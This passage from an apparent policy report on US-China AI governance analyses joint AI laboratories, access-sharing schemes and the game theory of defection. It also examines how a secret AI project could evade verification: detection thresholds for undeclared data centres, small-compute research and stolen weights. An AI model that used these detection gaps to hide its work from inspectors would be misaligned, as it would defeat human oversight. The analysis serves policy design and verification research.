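Kokotajlo now thinks the United States might do better to regulate its own companies first and then see what China does. China's spending on AI and the rules it set for its own companies would be better evidence of its intentions than the quality of their next models. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so their progress would probably slow whether or not Beijing had chosen restraint.

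## The case for building AI jointly and sharing the gains

Advocates of joint development want rival countries to go beyond promising restraint and build the most advanced AI together, or at least share the gains. They argue that a government guaranteed a share has no need to win the race and, as under mutual assured prosperity, has a reason to want its partner's work to succeed.

The case for sharing is strongest when the gains are enormous. Suppose superintelligence would make a country 100 times as rich if it kept all the proceeds, and 50 times as rich if it kept half. Extra wealth usually matters less to people the more they already have, so economists often measure the value of wealth by its logarithm. On that scale, keeping everything is worth ln 100, or about 4.6, keeping half is worth ln 50, or about 3.9, and losing the race and growing no richer is worth ln 1, or zero. The country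 should therefore prefer a secure half to racing for everything unless its chance of winning is above 3.9/4.6, or about 85 per cent.

A government that wanted AI only for medicine and growth would be foolish to race on those terms, but one that wanted dominance might race anyway, because rivals cannot share dominance. Real governments want some of both, so it is hard to say how large a share of the gains would satisfy them.

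*Towards mutually assured cooperation* proposes that nations start with modest milestones and strengthen them over time, with ways to slow or pause development during a dispute. Other proposals are more specific about what the partners would share, which ranges from an entire laboratory to safety research alone.

### One laboratory

Many people call for a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. They mean very different things by it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the comparison in 2025 for a programme of public and private investment in large data centres. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

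CERN is a poor model for a laboratory of that second kind because it publishes its results, does no military work, and makes discoveries that no member could use to threaten another. The closer precedent is the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. Its first version, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, would have given an international authority ownership of the world's uranium mines and sole control of every dangerous plant. The authority would have spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would still have plants on theirs.

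Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing stocks destroyed before any controls began, and it refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed because it needed Soviet support.

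*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure on growing hostility between the superpowers, fears for sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The plan gave that impression largely because Moscow would have had to open its territory while only the Americans had bombs, and then trust them to hand the bombs over. A country leading in AI would be asking for the same kind of trust if it offered to contribute its best models last.

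Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in the episode. Between 1944 and 1951, influential people seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence. A sudden shock from AI might create a similar opportunity, but the one in the 1940s passed without an agreement.

### The space station and ITER

Rivals have built other expensive things together. In 1998 the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries signed the agreement that governs the International Space Station. Each partner owns the modules it supplies and keeps legal authority over them. Russia does most of the work of keeping the station at the right altitude, while American solar panels supply most of the electricity, so neither country can easily run its half alone. Any partner may leave on a year's notice. Russia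 stayed after it annexed Crimea in 2014 and after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although Russian officials repeatedly threatened to leave.

From 2011 to 2020 the United States had no spacecraft of its own that could carry people, so it depended on Russia to take its astronauts to the International Space Station, and NASA paid up to about $90 million per seat. The station never included China. Since 2011 American law has barred NASA from working directly with Chinese agencies without special approval, and China responded by building its own station. The United States was willing to share a space station with a former enemy that was short of money, but not with China, its current rival in AI.

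China and the United States are members of ITER, a project to build an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. They signed its founding agreement in 2006 with the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The EU, as host, pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each, mostly by making components. All members get access to the resulting technology. No member could leave in the first ten years, and one that leaves later still owes its share of the construction cost.

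ITER's members have kept working together, but progress has been slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that the project is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies are on track to overtake it. Seven governments each insist on making some of the parts, which slows construction. A joint AI laboratory that moved at this pace would soon fall behind private companies, which explains why Hausenloy and his co-authors would forbid anyone else to compete with the one they propose.

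Neither the space station nor the fusion project gave its members much reason to defect. A country that left the space station would take a few modules that worked badly on their own, and fusion power is decades from making money. But advanced AI may be valuable immediately, and a departing partner could take a copy on a few hard drives.

### Access in return for rules

A leading country could keep its laboratories and share access to what they produce. Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed such a scheme in 2024 under the name "Chips for Peace". As *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes it, member states would regulate their own most advanced AI to reduce its risks, share its benefits broadly, and together deny chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out. Both the shared benefits and the threat of being denied chips would encourage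 countries to join.

O'Keefe modelled the scheme on Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower wanted the nuclear powers to contribute uranium to an international agency, which would give it to other countries for power and medicine. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but its stock of fuel stayed small because countries preferred to deal directly with suppliers. The United States signed dozens of such deals for research reactors, training and fuel.

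The weakness of Atoms for Peace was that countries could use peaceful supplies to make weapons. In the 1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, and neither supplier demanded inspections. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful explosion. Suppliers then formed a group to tighten their conditions. However, most countries that received help never built a bomb, and many accepted inspections that they might otherwise have refused.

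Diversion would be easier with AI in one respect, because a chip that a hospital uses to read scans can also help train a weapon. But a supplier can keep the chips in its own data centres and rent out their use, or let foreigners send questions to a model without giving them a copy. It can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, whereas Canada could not cut India off from plutonium it had already extracted. The supplier permanently loses that power once a customer has a copy of the model's weights, because the customer can run the model itself and make more copies.

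Rented access creates a different problem, because a supplier that can cut off a customer for cheating can also cut off an honest one over an unrelated dispute. A country that feared this would not consider its share secure and would keep trying to build its own chips.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China are each assembling a group of partners, but neither group yet matches O'Keefe's design. The American one, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 and focuses on chips and other supplies. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, agreed to act together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Asked about the agreement, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed closed and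 exclusive groupings.

China's own project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The agreement promises "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). President Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". However, WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

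SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's three priorities: training and joint research for developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with those who need it, and supporting the UN's work on AI. By August, WAICO had 37 members, which by a Chinese estimate cover nearly half the world's land and people. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but most have little AI technology of their own. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the EU signed at the launch.

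On 6 November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Russia's government had accepted the agreement by 18 November, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported. The Russian business site Klerk reported that the agreement took effect on 26 November, but that may be only the date Russia's own decree took effect.

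The WAICO agreement needs just three ratifications to enter into force. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees a potential problem because nobody knows when the other signatories will follow. WAICO's Council needs a quorum of two thirds of its members, and if it can't reach consensus, it decides by two thirds of those voting. With 38 members, 18 votes could be enough, but with only three members, two countries could make decisions for an organization that claims to speak for the developing world.

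Members have begun to say what they want from WAICO. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models at the organization's first summit, in Beijing. WAICO offers poorer countries help they may badly need, but so far none of its stated priorities guarantees members a fixed amount of computing power or model access, or a say in how Chinese companies develop their best systems.

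WAICO also does little about the rivalry between the United States and China. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join before the November summit in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. An American government that thinks it is ahead is unlikely to join an organization that China founded and hosts. A commentary from CEIAS, a Central European research institute, calls China's bid for leadership in AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" for now, but warns Europe against dismissing it.

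### A share of the proceeds

A leader could share the money instead of the technology. In 2020 O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that reached an extraordinary level relative to world economic output. Because such profits are unlikely, making the promise costs a company almost nothing, so companies might agree to it more readily. Governments could make similar promises to each other.

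Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, shows how partners can divide the proceeds of a technology that one of them dominates. When it began in 1964, the American partner held a share of about 61 per cent. Under later rules, each country's investment and share of the returns were based on its use of the satellites, so the American share fell as other countries used them more. Intelsat's terms were good enough for American allies with no satellites of their own, but not for the Soviet Union, which organised a smaller rival network. Russia joined only in 1991.

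Payments are also subject to the commitment problem, since a country with sole control of superintelligence could stop paying. Partners would therefore do better with assets they held from the start, such as data centres on their own soil or part ownership of the companies, than with a promise of money later.

### Safety research alone

Under the least ambitious design, rivals share only AI safety research. American and Soviet scientists did something like this in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to test their verification methods. Bucknall and colleagues examine what rivals could safely do together on AI and consider four risks. Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

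| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Methods to confirm how much computing power a developer used | A rival studies the hardware or builds in a hidden flaw |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country shapes the standard to suit its own firms |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses the cluster to build harmful systems |
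| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | The tests expose secrets or show how to improve a model |

Verification and protocols seem to be the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Protocols mostly write down what both sides already know, so neither reveals much by working on them together. In joint work on verification, a partner might plant a "backdoor" that would let it fake compliance later. To guard against this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

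Evaluations are harder to share safely because a good test tries to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to think step by step greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. A country that shared such a technique to help test for danger would also show its rival how to make a stronger model.

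Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and in AI safety China has been the Americans' most frequent partner since 2017. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperating in each area of AI safety, but leave the benefits for later work. Safety research would make a race less dangerous, but by itself it would do little to change each country's reasons for racing.

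### When a partner would leave

A joint project is likely to last only if each country expects to gain at least as much by staying as by leaving. Suppose two countries run a project that yields 10 a year and split it equally. If each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, staying is worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 and so on, which sums to 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 for each country. Suppose also that exclusive control of the technology would be worth 200, and that a country which leaves and fails to gain it gets nothing. Leaving is then worth 200 times the chance of gaining exclusive control, so a country would gain more on average by leaving once that chance is above 25 per cent.

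That bar can fall for several reasons, which the table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of staying | Chance of winning above which a country leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25% |
| Faster progress doubles the prize to 400 | 50 | 12.5% |
| The country receives 3 a year, not 5 | 30 | 15% |
| It can take a copy of the model, worth 20 even if it fails to win | 50 | 17% |
| It sees a 10% chance each year that payments will end for good | 26 | 13% |

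Faster progress makes leaving the joint project more attractive only if it raises the value of sole control more than it raises the project's gains. That is likely if a lead of a few months can grow into a much larger one. Leaving is also more attractive if a country can take the model weights with it. It would then lose less if it failed to gain sole control, and it would be more likely to succeed because it would not have to start from nothing.

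If all four changes happen together, staying is worth about 16 to a country. The copied model is worth 20 to it even if it leaves and fails, so it should leave even with no chance of winning.

Doubts about payment can also reinforce themselves. A country that suspects its partner of planning to leave will expect fewer payments, so it has less reason to stay, and its partner can reason the same way. The project then becomes a stag hunt in which each side watches for signs that the other may leave.

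Partners can also make leaving less attractive. If each deposited 20 with a third party and lost it by leaving, a country would leave only when its chance of winning was above 35 per cent. Under a similar rule, a member that leaves ITER still owes its share of the construction cost. Designers could also divide the project, as the space station was divided, so that neither partner's half is much use alone.

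If the countries are too confident of winning alone, no division of the proceeds will satisfy both. In the example, the joint project is worth 100 and sole control is worth 200. If one country thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of winning alone and the other thinks it has a 20 per cent chance, they need shares worth 80 and 40 to stay. Those shares total 120, which is more than the project is worth. An agreement is possible only if the two chances add up to less than 50 per cent.

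A country has more reason to stay in a joint project if losing a race is worse than getting nothing. Suppose the loser would be at the winner's mercy, which it counts as a loss of 100, and each country has an even chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = 50, the same as staying, so any risk of war or of losing control of the AI makes staying better. Joint development therefore appeals most to governments that fear defeat and doubt they would win. A leading country that is confident of winning needs a larger share of the gains or better evidence of the danger.

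The calculation also assumes that a country can leave only openly. But a partner could secretly build its own system while still collecting its share of the gains, so a joint project needs a way to detect secret development as much as a pause does.

### Relative gains, leaks and concentrated power

Under an equal split, a joint laboratory would give China more new technology than it gave the United States, because American companies are some months ahead. Washington might refuse because of these relative gains. The partners could respond with unequal shares, as Intelsat did. Powell's argument that a gap matters only if a rival can exploit it by force also eases the concern, since nuclear deterrence makes using force harder. It is less reassuring if the AI itself might overcome that deterrence.

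The fear of leaks is well founded. Engineers in a joint laboratory learn how its models work and take that knowledge home. Partners could keep the model weights in a sealed building in a third country and split the keys, so that nobody could open the system alone. This would make the weights harder to steal, but the building would need guards whom both governments trusted, and engineers could still share what they remembered.

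Some advocates reply that secrecy fails anyway. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got through even the Manhattan Project's security, and he concluded that rivals would stay close behind an equally well-guarded AI project. If he is right, a leading country gives up less by sharing than it thinks. But a joint laboratory would also struggle to keep its work secret, and it would have to keep it from terrorists and from every country outside the project.

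A laboratory with no competitors would also hold enormous power. If its managers chose the wrong method or served one faction, nobody outside would have an equally capable system to help them notice or resist. Supporters answer that rival governments would watch each other from inside, and that requiring both to approve major decisions would stop either from using the laboratory alone. They add that the likely alternative is one government or company with the same power and no partner to restrain it. This is a good reply as long as the partners distrust each other, but the arrangement offers less protection if they collude at everyone else's expense.

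Countries outside the partnership have the most reason to worry about that. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whom the same review discusses, warn that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen the divide between rich and poor countries, a complaint many governments already make about the nuclear order. Chips for Peace tries to address this complaint by committing members to share the benefits broadly. But members could break that commitment with little fear of retaliation, because the countries waiting for their share would have no chips to withhold.

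## Whether secret cheating can be found and answered in time

A pause and a joint laboratory would both fail if one partner could secretly build a better system before the other could respond. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance, asked in an interview about pausing dangerous AI development, said he did not know, partly because China might carry on.

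The American negotiator Paul Nitze set the usual standard for verifying arms control agreements during the Senate's hearings on the INF Treaty. The physicist David Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes him as saying the United States must be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and deny the other side any benefit from it. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of small violations that pose no immediate risk.

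Suppose a country gets 2.5 by keeping an agreement, 3.2 from a secret breakout that succeeds, and 1 if its rival finds out in time and the race resumes. If the chance of timely discovery is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, so keeping the agreement is at least as good once *q* reaches about 32 per cent. If the rival's response is so weak that a country caught cheating still gets 2, *q* must be at least 58 per cent. If it still gets more than 2.5, even certain discovery will not deter it.

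### Missiles and germs

The INF Treaty was the first to put American and Soviet inspectors on each other's soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). Within 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each side also kept up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what left the plant.

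The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty. The United States listed six Soviet violations, which Hafemeister attributes mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. In one, Soviet officials refused for ten days to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving Votkinsk. But the Soviet Union had given three East European allies 72 SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The United States learnt of them only in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its share.

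The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991, which allowed each side 6,000 warheads. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) concluded that American intelligence could count missiles in silos and on submarines with virtual certainty, but that its ability to monitor spare mobile missiles was "questionable". The director of central intelligence could say only that the Soviets had probably not hidden several hundred or more. According to *Verifying START*, such gaps seemed tolerable because both sides would keep such large forces that only large-scale cheating would matter, and that would be easy to detect. A hundred hidden warheads would have added less than 2 per cent to the Soviet total. The Senate committee admitted that it would have worried much more if the Soviet Union had still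 been united and aggressive.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, until tens of thousands of people worked in it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government suspected a leak from the site, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the Americans had no right to inspect the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, revealed much of the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, though the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence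 still feared that year that it might be continuing.

The lack of inspections was only part of the reason the programme stayed secret for so long. A plant that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines, whereas a missile base is large and has no civilian use. The violation also gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, because American nuclear forces could still retaliate. In AI, a large data centre is about as conspicuous as a missile base, but people can work on algorithms in an ordinary office. If a small lead in AI can grow into dominance, a secret project could matter far more than a hundred hidden warheads did.

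The INF Treaty later showed that detection can achieve little without a strong response. Its inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided. Some time after 2010, the United States noticed that Russia was developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. A former State Department official recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) raising it with the Russians more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016, when they would not acknowledge that the missile existed. They later admitted to the Trump administration that it did, but denied that it was a ground-launched missile of intermediate range. RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* argues that an immediate inspection would have left Moscow little room for denial. That may be so, but Washington knew enough to accuse Russia publicly in 2014, and Russia still deployed several battalions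 of the missile before the United States left the treaty.

### What inspectors could check

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification of an AI agreement into three tasks: tracking new chips, checking that declared chips do no forbidden work, and finding undeclared chips. They think governments could manage the first two with existing means if they were willing to take strong enough measures.

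New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production at the few plants involved.

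In declared data centres, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the work a developer said it had done. If doubts remained, they could have the power cut and check that it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten base their confidence on this last resort, but a government would be reluctant to switch off data centres its economy relied on. Less drastic methods are not ready. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist at the necessary standard, such as meters built into chips and mathematical proofs of what a developer trained.

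Each side would also have to trust the equipment used for checking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to record the data going into and out of a group of AI chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from the record whether the chips had been used in a way that broke the rules.

Undeclared data centres are the weak point in detecting secret cheating. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They estimate that satellites and other methods can find most data centres with at least 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, or about 10 megawatts of power demand. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from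 ordinary buildings. These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the data centres. The 10,000-chip figure also rests on a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Whether that is good enough depends on the agreement's limit. If each H100 carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 of them would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations, the limit on a training run in two proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. It would reach 10²⁴, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in about three days. MIRI's draft would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, which inspectors could do if its owner had declared it. A looser limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it permits more dangerous work.

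Better algorithms make any limit less protective, because they let a developer get the same capability from fewer chips. MIRI would therefore restrict some research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check such restrictions, many of which concern people. Inspectors could interview researchers, as they may interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They could work full-time inside AI companies, much as regulators have worked at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers' families and pay the whistleblowers themselves, as the US financial regulator has done, paying over $2 billion since 2010.

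Measures like these might expose a large secret programme, since someone in it might talk. They are less likely to reveal a few people running small experiments. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so advancing the frontier eventually takes much more computing power. The number of people able to do such work is also small, probably in the tens of thousands.

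AI could remove that last advantage by doing the research itself. Copies of an AI researcher are harder to find than human researchers, and they have no families to take into exile. But inspectors could record everything a declared AI system did without the objections people would raise to being recorded that way themselves.

Stolen model weights are also hard to detect, because a thief copies them and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. An inspector who counts chips cannot tell whether the model running on them is stolen. The theft could let a country skip the large training run that inspectors were watching for. The country would still need many chips to serve the model to large numbers of users or to improve it much, and those chips would be easier to find than the stolen weights.

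### How long the response window lasts

Detecting cheating helps only if rivals still have time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), calculates how much time they would have during a pause such as the one in Plan A.

Suppose a leader halts while a follower six months behind carries on. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's methods. In Gan's model, diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it brings less and less as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research moved at a steady speed, it would catch up after

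lead × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*,

where *u* is how much faster the follower gains from diffusion than from its own research when the leader halts. If *u* is 4, diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress at that moment, and a six-month lead lasts 6 × 5 × ln 5 / 4, or about 12 months. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, puts the share at 81 per cent. Nobody has measured this share. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent.

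If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but Gan assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips, so it needs less time to catch up. After a year of honest pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. In the main example, the leader can restart at once, so its response window equals the follower's catch-up time.

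Monitoring finds evidence of cheating at random times, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance of at least one finding in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With Gan's payoffs from the example at the start of this section, this chance must be at least 32 per cent, so *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. For a 12-month window, one finding every 31 months on average is enough.

Monitoring that produces *m* findings a month reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Without that reduction, a country gets 2.5 from cooperation and 1 from a race, so it will accept a reduction of at most 1.5, which limits monitoring to 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

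| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Most that each country will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but the burden of that monitoring would outweigh the agreement's value to the countries. The pause in Plan A is meant to last five years.

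Gan then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
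| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | It cannot start |

Verified safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable, without making cheating more attractive. In Gan's example, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which makes a 5.4-month window long enough. When monitoring costs half as much, the model stops applying at month 31.8, but this does not mean the agreement fails then. Too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up before it ends.

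The last row of the table is a problem for advocates of restraint. In the previous sections, rivals at the same level had less reason to gamble on overtaking each other, but in Gan's model, the closer rivals are, the less time they have to respond to cheating. If the two were exactly level, a secret advance would put the cheat ahead at once. An agreement could then work only if the cheat needed a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage.

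### How far to trust the dates

In the scenario behind the model, AI goes from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed. The date of 18.9 months is based on the assumption that governments put the risk at 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races, and 40 per cent if both race, and does not depend on the 75 per cent figure.

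When Gan uses the scenario's own risks instead, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower pull ahead than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. After six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the threat to be believable. If the full-speed risk were 25 per cent, the threat would be believable from the start, but cooperation would be worth too little to justify much monitoring, and the agreement would fail almost immediately. These results make 18.9 months a poor forecast for any real agreement. The mechanism is more robust, since the response window shrinks in every version of the model that starts with one.

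The model also assumes that deterrence is enough, even though a country that did cheat would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Few governments would accept that risk. To cut a cheater's chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.19 findings a month. Each country would then lose 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes, but not the risk that inspectors might learn things that help their own side. Coe and Vaynman think this risk is the main reason arms control is rare. If including it doubled the cost of monitoring, Gan's agreement could not start. Gan also assumes that every finding is true, but real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms, a problem Arnold also sees in a regime of mutual sabotage.

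Other assumptions may make the outlook too pessimistic. Gan treats a leader as having lost its position once the follower passes its frozen models. But in his simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpassed human scientists. Breaking out would benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead. Gan also takes the growth in computing power as given, although some proposals would cap chip production. If computing power stopped growing when the pause began, the follower's catch-up time would not shrink, and the window would stay above 6.89 months. Such a cap would be expensive for chip makers and their customers, but trackers already have to watch the few factories it would apply to.

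### Trials that could settle it

In 1987 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation of a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. Six agencies in his administration had split three to three over the evidence. Joint measurements at the Soviet test site in 1988 helped settle the matter, and the United States withdrew the charge in 1990. According to Hafemeister, the Americans had not allowed enough for the difference in geology between the Soviet site and their own in Nevada.

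The United States and China could run a similar trial in one data centre each. The host would stage forbidden training runs among ordinary ones, and visiting inspectors would try to tell them apart. If they caught 20 out of 20 forbidden runs, observers could be 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate for violations of that kind was at least 86 per cent. Violations by a determined cheat might be harder to catch than staged ones. The trial would also show how often inspectors flagged honest work. The host's security staff could record what the inspectors had learnt about its models, which would give both governments some idea of how much inspections compromise security, a factor Gan leaves out.

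Each government could test the search for undeclared sites by asking analysts to find data centres of different sizes in its own country, then comparing their answers with a complete list. Officials could also rehearse their response to a finding, and time how long they take to agree that it is real and to restart development. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement by eight months.

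Research on algorithms would be the hardest thing to check, because a country cannot prove that nobody in it has found a better algorithm. But an independent group could use AI companies' records of past experiments to find out how often discoveries made on a few chips still worked in large models. The group could then estimate how far a secret project could get before it needed a data centre big enough for others to detect.

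## What the United States and China have done about AI so far

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by Treasury Secretary Bessent's account, to keep people involved in major military decisions. They have not inspected each other's AI, even as a trial in one data centre. Over the same period each has restricted the other's access to its technology, and President Trump has said repeatedly that he means to win the competition over AI.

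### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and President Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Fudan CGAIG, a university AI governance centre in Shanghai, traces the present dialogue to that agreement. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. Both governments published accounts of the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports no major agreement in those accounts and describes the meeting as mostly about "setting up the table". No second round took place before Biden left office.

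Biden and Xi got further when they met in Lima that November. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The agreement was difficult to reach, even though hardly anybody wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies.

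The Lima statement required little new from Washington, which had already adopted the rule for its own forces in 2022. Neither side can check whether the other follows the rule. It also covers only the decision to launch, so a president who fired missiles because an AI gave a false warning of an attack would still be complying.

### Beijing, May 2026

The next formal step came in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a new government dialogue on AI. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the dialogue a few days later. In Xinhua's account, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of promoting AI's development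 and improving its governance, but didn't mention a protocol or terrorists.

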